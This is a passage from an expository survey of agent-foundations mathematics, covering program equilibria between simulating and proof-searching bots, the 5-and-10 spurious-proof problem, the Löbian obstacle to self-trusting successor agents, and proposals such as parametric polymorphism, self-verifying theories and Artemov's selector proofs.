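A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but this loses information. In the paper's example, Ben and Cleo can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Ann can punish one of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If Ann simulates Ben and sees him defect, she can't tell whether he defected first or was responding to a simulated defection by Cleo, so she doesn't know whom to punish.

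In the paper's solution, all programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to draw a number T, its position in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, the program moves immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs in every earlier round by passing them the sequence with some of its first entries removed, so that each draws that round as its position. The simulations are therefore at most T levels deep, and the program gets a whole history of play instead of a single move.

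This method can take a lot of computation if a program repeats every simulation wherever it occurs. With three players and T = 19, there are 4¹⁹ runs in total, or nearly 3 × 10¹¹. Only 57 of the simulated runs are distinct, one for each player and round, so storing their results makes the calculation manageable.

With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any combination of expected payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for programs that compare source codes. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach every combination that his can. They can still reach almost all of them, and sustain cooperation, in games like Ann's, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each move. Exactly which outcomes they can reach in other games is an open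 question.

### What a proof can do that a simulation cannot

The record of a finished simulation is a kind of proof of what the program does, so proof search with a high enough limit can find out anything that a simulation can. Some facts can be proved but not simulated. For example, a short proof can establish that a program counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then cooperates, but no simulation will get that far. A proof can also deal with a circle of programs without running any of them, so FairBot doesn't need to cooperate at random to break the circle, and a defector never exploits FairBot. Since one proof can cover the whole group, adding a third player doesn't make the number of simulations explode.

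Simulation works better than proof search when a program is hard to understand. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run it. Oesterheld also argues that simulation takes less computation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* replies that proof search can be faster if it first tries the statements that would resolve the circular reasoning. That seems right for programs whose design is known, because a person can work out the proof beforehand, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar opponent.

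Oesterheld's program and FairBot can cooperate with each other. If there is a proof in arithmetic that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates, and Oesterheld's program does too, either by chance or by copying FairBot. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The note on compatibility gives this argument for unlimited proof search and treats the limit on proof length as a detail. But the limit greatly affects the running time, because with ε = 0.05 Oesterheld's program has to run FairBot's entire proof search in 95 per cent of games.

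## Deciding and trusting by proof

FairBot searches for proofs about its opponent. An agent can also search for proofs about itself, either to compare its possible actions or to decide whether it can leave its work to a successor that reasons the same way. Löb's theorem can guarantee a proof that leads the agent to choose a worse action, and it rules out the proof the agent would need before trusting its successor.

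### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the value of the bill it takes and U the number of dollars it gets. The agent is a program, the world is a one-line program that sets U equal to A, and the agent has the source code of both. In a design by Vladimir Slepnev, the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = a, then U = n" for each action a, then takes the action with the highest n.

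*Embedded Agency* analyses a simpler agent, which takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 leads to more money than the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let S be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

Suppose S is provable and the search is long enough to find a proof. The agent then takes the $5, so U = 5 and the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and an "if … then" statement with a false first part counts as true. Arithmetic can prove from the source code that if S is provable, then S is true (⊢ □S → S), so ⊢ S by Löb's theorem. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

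The sentence the system proved, "A = 10 → U = 0", is true, but only because the agent does not take the $10. The agent mistakes it for a prediction of what taking the $10 would bring. Such proofs are called spurious. Searching longer doesn't correct the mistake, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that this agent doesn't really compare anything, because its programmer told it to look for one arbitrary statement. That objection is fair for this simple agent. An agent that instead tries to prove that the $10 is better, and takes the $5 by default, would end up with the $10 by the same argument.

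Slepnev's example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* is harder to dismiss. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents are attempts to formalise.) His agent accepts any valid proof that some action is best, and gets its proofs from a separate program. A malicious program can search through all proofs and stop only at a proof of S. If S is provable, the agent receives the proof, checks it and takes the $5, which makes S true. So Löb's theorem applies again, even though the agent's own code favours neither bill.

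Searching the shortest proofs first helps in this world, since "A = 10 → U = 10" follows from a single line of code. But *Embedded Agency* points out that as the world becomes harder to predict, genuine proofs get longer and spurious ones hardly do. If the world's program took a much longer computation to reach the same result, the spurious proof could be the shorter one.

Uncertainty doesn't reliably solve the problem either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of facing this choice can reason the same way within that 95 per cent. An uncertain agent may also expect strange consequences from actions it rejects. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and expects a damaged agent to do badly. It therefore always turns left, even if the road on the right is better.

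### Agents that never compare

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. To find the best action, an agent needs a proof about every action, including those it won't take, and a sound system can prove almost anything about those.

A satisficer looks only for an action that provably reaches a fixed target, say U ≥ 7. If it acted on a proof of "A = 5 → U ≥ 7", it would take the $5 and the system would have proved a falsehood. With a sound system, it therefore never takes the $5 because of such a proof. However, somebody has to choose the target, and a satisficer with a target of $3 might take either bill.

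Fallenstein also considers a more realistic agent, the meliorizer, which takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another action is better. It is as vulnerable as the maximiser. The simple agent above is a meliorizer whose fallback is taking the $10.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Slepnev proposed a repair known as playing chicken. Before the agent acts on any conditional, it looks for proofs of "A ≠ 5" and "A ≠ 10". If it finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once.

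A consistent system contains no proof that would trigger this rule. If the agent found a proof of A ≠ 10, it would take the $10. Because the agent's search is finite, the system could then also prove A = 10 by working through the search step by step, which would make the system inconsistent.

The rule also blocks the argument for S. Suppose S is provable. The world's code gives a proof of "A = 10 → U = 10", and the second half of S says "A = 10 → U = 0". Together they imply A ≠ 10. If the agent's search covers this proof, the rule makes the agent take the $10 and get $10, so S is false. Löb's theorem would need the provability of S to imply S, but here it implies that S is false, so the theorem can't be used to prove S. The agent finds only the conditionals that match the world's code and takes the $10.

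This protection depends on the length and order of the searches. Suppose a spurious proof has 10,000 characters and the honest proof has 2,000. The proof of A ≠ 10 that combines them has a little over 12,000, so the agent must search proofs up to that length before it may trust a conditional with a 10,000-character proof. In a blind search over 64 symbols, the extra 2,000 characters multiply the work by 64²⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,600 digits. The agent also can't know in advance how long the honest proof is. If that proof is too long, the search misses the contradiction and the agent may accept a spurious proof.

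Playing chicken also makes an agent's action harder to prove. If the search has no length limit, the agent's own system can never prove what the agent will do, since a proof that it takes one bill is also a proof that it doesn't take the other. Proving that it takes the $10 requires assuming that the system is consistent, so an observer needs PA+1 to predict an agent that plays chicken in PA. This matters when others want to rely on the agent. A FairBot that searches in PA will never find a proof that a chicken-player cooperates, so it defects whatever the chicken-player does. If both searches have limits, the FairBot has to search further than the chicken-player does.

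The rule also commits the agent to taking any action it proves it won't take. If the agent's axioms turned out to be inconsistent, it could prove that it won't do something disastrous, and then do it.

### What a modal version can do

The level-by-level method for matches between modal agents also works for decisions. A modal version of the agent, which is a satisficer, starts with the best outcome and checks whether any action provably leads to it. If none does, it tries the next best outcome, and so on. In the original problem, it finds "A = 10 → U = 10" and takes the $10 without playing chicken.

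This agent can still miss the better option when its proof system is too weak. Suppose the $10 bill is in a box that opens only if PA is consistent, and a locked box pays nothing. The box opens, but PA can't prove that it does. For each outcome, the agent first looks for a proof that choosing the $10 leads to that outcome.

| Level | Agent in PA | Agent in PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses the box, gets 0 | Chooses the box, gets 0 |
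| 1 | Takes the $5 | Chooses the box, gets 10 |
| 2 and above | Takes the $5 | Chooses the box, gets 10 |

At level 0 every sentence counts as provable and PA counts as inconsistent, so the agent in PA chooses the box and finds it locked. This makes "A = 10 → U = 10" false at level 0 and therefore unprovable at all higher levels. At level 1 the agent takes the $5 because it can prove the absurd sentence "A = 5 → U = 10", which was true at level 0 only because the agent didn't take the $5 there. From level 2 on it takes the $5 because it can prove that this pays $5. The agent in PA+1 ignores level 0 and gets the $10.

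More generally, suppose that the payoff of each action stops changing at some level N and depends on the agent only through the action it takes. Then an agent that searches for proofs in PA+N gets the best possible payoff. It can prove the best action's payoff, and if it acted on a proof that some action had a higher payoff, the proof's conclusion would be false.

No single N is high enough for every problem. A box that opens only if PA+N is consistent defeats the agent in PA+N just as the first box defeated the agent in PA. One can also write a world that computes a given modal agent's choice and puts the money on the other action. Another agent can easily collect that money, so these worlds are as contrived as TrollBot. The result also doesn't cover worlds that depend on what is provable about the agent, such as a game against FairBot.

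### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 paper, announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build their own successors. An agent tiles if it approves building agents that are much like it and share its goals, and those agents then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

The agents are satisficers. Each has a formal system and a goal G, and takes an action b only if it finds a proof of b → G. Before a parent that uses system S₁ builds a child that uses S₂, it must prove that building the child will achieve G.

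The parent knows that the child will take an action b only if S₂ proves b → G. It doesn't know which action that will be, because it builds the child to handle situations the parent can't foresee. So the parent needs the general principle that for every b, if S₂ proves b → G, then b → G is true.

If the child uses the parent's own system, Löb's theorem applies to each of these implications. A system that proves □(b → G) → (b → G) already proves b → G. The parent could therefore prove that every possible action achieves the goal, including actions that prevent it. A sound system can't prove this, so the parent can't approve a child that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

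The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can build one that uses T₂, and so on down to T₀. The T₀ agent can't approve any successor that reasons in PA. If the first agent uses T₁₀₀ and a new generation takes over every year, the line ends after a century.

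Starting with a stronger system only delays the end of the sequence. The union of all these systems, T_ω, trusts every Tₙ, but if a parent uses T_ω, a child with a weaker system must use some particular Tₙ, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and each later generation moves down by one. Logicians can extend the list past T_ω using Cantor's infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each generation's system also proves less than its parent's, whereas a designer would want successors to reason better.

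Broadening the rule for when a machine may act doesn't help much. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that may act if it proves a condition C, or proves that C is provable. The machine may prove "C is true or C is provable" without proving either half. For example, let C be the consistency of arithmetic. If arithmetic is inconsistent, it proves everything, including C, so C is either true or provable. The machine can show that it would be right to act in either case, but the rule still doesn't permit it to act. Adding a truth predicate to the system doesn't solve the problem. A predicate that covers only the original system doesn't apply to reasoning that uses the new predicate, and one that covers everything leads to the liar paradox.

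### A chain that never ends and a button nobody presses

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that shows what is wrong with relying on an endless series of systems T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in which each proves that the next is sound. Such a series is appealing because no system in it would have to trust itself.

The procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for a later one to press, comes back here without an oracle. Agent i uses Tᵢ and presses unless it finds a proof that some later agent will. Agent 1 can reason as follows:

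1. Agent 2 either presses or doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, it has found a proof in T₂ that a later agent presses.
3. T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, so in that case a later agent does press.
4. Either way, somebody after agent 1 presses.

So agent 1 doesn't press the button. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3, and each later agent does the same about its own successor. No agent ever presses the button, even though every agent has proved that one will.

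The systems can be consistent because each can have nonstandard models, which satisfy its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, somebody presses the button on a day whose number is infinite. The theorem says that if every system in an endless series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of their models are nonstandard. So even if the systems are consistent, their proofs that somebody will press the button don't ensure that anybody presses it on an actual day.

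### Parametric polymorphism

Programmers call a function polymorphic if the same code works for many types of data. Parametric polymorphism applies this idea to trust, by giving every generation the same system T with an unspecified whole number κ. To PA it adds the axioms

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provable in T itself. If κ is positive, everything T proves about κ is therefore true of κ − 1.

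These axioms are true for every whole number κ, by induction. For κ = 0 they are trivially true. If they are true for κ = n, then all theorems of T hold for κ = n, which makes the axioms true for κ = n + 1. Löb's theorem doesn't make T inconsistent, because T can't prove that κ is positive and so can't derive the unconditional principle □φ → φ.

Each agent now takes an action only if T proves that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. Suppose a parent is deciding whether to approve a child that uses the same T and rule and will take over one step later. If κ = 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the child will have proved that nothing goes wrong in its own κ steps, and the axiom lets the parent conclude this for κ − 1 of them. The parent has checked the step before the child takes over, so all κ steps are covered and it can approve the child. The child can approve its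 own successor by the same proof. Since the axioms hold for every whole number κ, nothing ever goes wrong.

The method only suits goals whose failure would show up after a finite time, such as "the reactor never overheats" or "someone presses the button by Friday". A goal such as pressing the button eventually has no deadline, so its failure never shows up at any particular step. An agent in T can't leave such a goal to its successors, because doing so would require κ to be positive. This prevents endless procrastination, but it also rules out delegation that would have worked.

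The agents' trust also adds no mathematical strength. Any model of PA becomes a model of T if we set κ to 0, so T proves exactly the same sentences of ordinary arithmetic as PA.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a trust principle in HOL4, an existing program for constructing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). HOL is a formal system whose statements can refer to all functions or properties as well as to all individual objects. The principle is the one a parent needs: if φ is provable, then φ.

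To get it, they assume there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. With this assumption they build a model of HOL inside HOL. Everything provable in HOL is true in the model, because HOL is sound. They show that φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it, so φ itself is true.

Löb's theorem still holds, since HOL doesn't prove the assumption. A system that assumes one large cardinal trusts a system that doesn't, much as T₁ trusts PA. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the principle to model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves. For this they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, so their conclusion depends on sets that HOL can't prove exist.

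MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation ran into difficulties that weren't apparent from the theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism. A single symbol in HOL, such as the equals sign, applies to infinitely many types of object, which makes it harder to match its meaning inside the model with its meaning outside.

### Giving up certainty

Löb's theorem depends on the three conditions on provability from the section on FairBot, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose beliefs break one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who don't always know whether they know something. The resulting logic doesn't contain Löb's theorem. It describes people reasonably well, but it fits a proof-searching program less well, because provability in PA meets all three conditions and the designer can't change that.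 The logic therefore describes a different kind of agent but doesn't show how to build one.

Agents can also avoid the obstacle by reasoning probabilistically, as Armstrong observed in 2013 and the self-trust of logical inductors shows. But Armstrong didn't prove that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. That these are still sketches twelve years later suggests that proving tiling is harder than avoiding the obstacle.

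### Systems that assert their own consistency

Consistency is a weaker requirement than truth, but it would be enough for many purposes. Suppose a system proves that a program never outputs 1, but the program outputs 1 at step 500. The system can check the first 500 steps and prove the opposite, so it is inconsistent. If a system is consistent, its theorems that a program never produces a given output are therefore true. Gödel's second theorem shows that PA can't prove even its own consistency if it is consistent, but logicians have looked for systems that the theorem doesn't cover.

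Dan Willard has studied such systems since 1993. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) explains that they contain an axiom stating that the system itself is consistent. To avoid a contradiction, they treat multiplication as a relation among three numbers. Such a system can confirm that 6 times 7 is 42, but it doesn't assume that every two numbers have a product.

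This matters because multiplication produces enormous numbers quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, but squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Arguments like Gödel's need numbers large enough to encode proofs about proofs. Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) notes that two of his self-verifying systems fail if we add the assumption that multiplication always has a result. A related system can include that assumption for a version of the floating-point multiplication that computers use.

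Adding an axiom that the resulting system is consistent gives no more reason to trust the system, because an axiom isn't evidence. Willard showed that his systems can include such an axiom without becoming inconsistent, whereas adding one to PA would create a contradiction.

Pakhomov's *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) gives a more natural example. The theory proves the existence of each individual hereditarily finite set, that is, each finite set whose members are finite sets, and so on all the way down. Pudlák showed that no consistent theory that can interpret Robinson's arithmetic, a very weak theory of addition and multiplication, proves its own consistency. His theorem doesn't apply to Pakhomov's theory, because any finite selection of its axioms is true in some finite universe. But for the same reason, the theory can't prove that every number has a successor,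 since a proof uses only finitely many axioms and the largest number in a finite universe has no successor. An agent that plans for an open-ended future would almost certainly need to be able to prove this.

### Artemov's proofs of consistency one case at a time

Sergei Artemov keeps the whole of PA and changes what counts as a proof of consistency. Gödel expressed PA's consistency as a single sentence, Con(PA), which states that no x encodes a proof of 0 = 1. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) argues that David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, understood consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation. Artemov proves such a series with a selector proof, which consists of a method that produces a proof of each statement and a single proof that the method always works.

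He gives a simple example using PA^ω, the union of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, where each system after PA adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent. Any derivation in PA^ω is finite, so it uses only axioms from one of the systems in the series. PA^ω has the consistency of that system as an axiom, so the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. This method works for every derivation, although PA^ω can't prove its own consistency as a single sentence.

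For PA itself, the method starts from the most complicated formula in a given derivation. Tarski's theorem rules out a definition of truth for all sentences, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth up to that level. PA can use the formula for the derivation's level to show that every line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, the derivation doesn't end with it. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends selector proofs to stronger theories, including the standard set theory ZF.

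In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov concludes that the common reading of Gödel's theorem, that no system can prove its own consistency, is false. He argues that Con(PA) is too strong, because PA can't restrict "for every x" to ordinary numbers. He accepts Gödel's mathematics and disputes only its interpretation.

Artemov acknowledges that some selectors are worthless. Given x, such a selector checks whether x encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the selector uses the contradiction to "prove" that x isn't a proof of 0 = 1. PA can verify that this method never fails. Artemov replies that a selector must come from a genuine informal argument. He adds that Gödel's approach needs a similar judgement, since PA can prove some artificial sentences that look like statements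 of its consistency.

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side on the interpretation but proves a result that makes the difficulty precise. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T, that conditional is trivially true. By the same criterion, PA has no selector proof that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, although it has one for some other theories stronger than PA.

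The truism also holds for theories that nobody should trust. One example is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. By Gadsby's result, it also has a selector proof of its own consistency. Artemov can answer that no sound informal argument supports that selector, but then the informal argument is what justifies trust, and the agent can't use its formal system to tell whether a selector has such support.

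Artemov believes that his result removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. It suits a program that checks finished proofs. For any particular proof of φ, PA proves that if this is a proof of φ, then φ is true, so a parent can accept each of its child's proofs after seeing it. But the parent in the tiling problem must decide whether to build the child before those proofs exist. It would have to get from "for each x, PA proves that x is harmless" to "every x is harmless", and that step requires the general trust in PA's theorems that Löb's theorem rules out.
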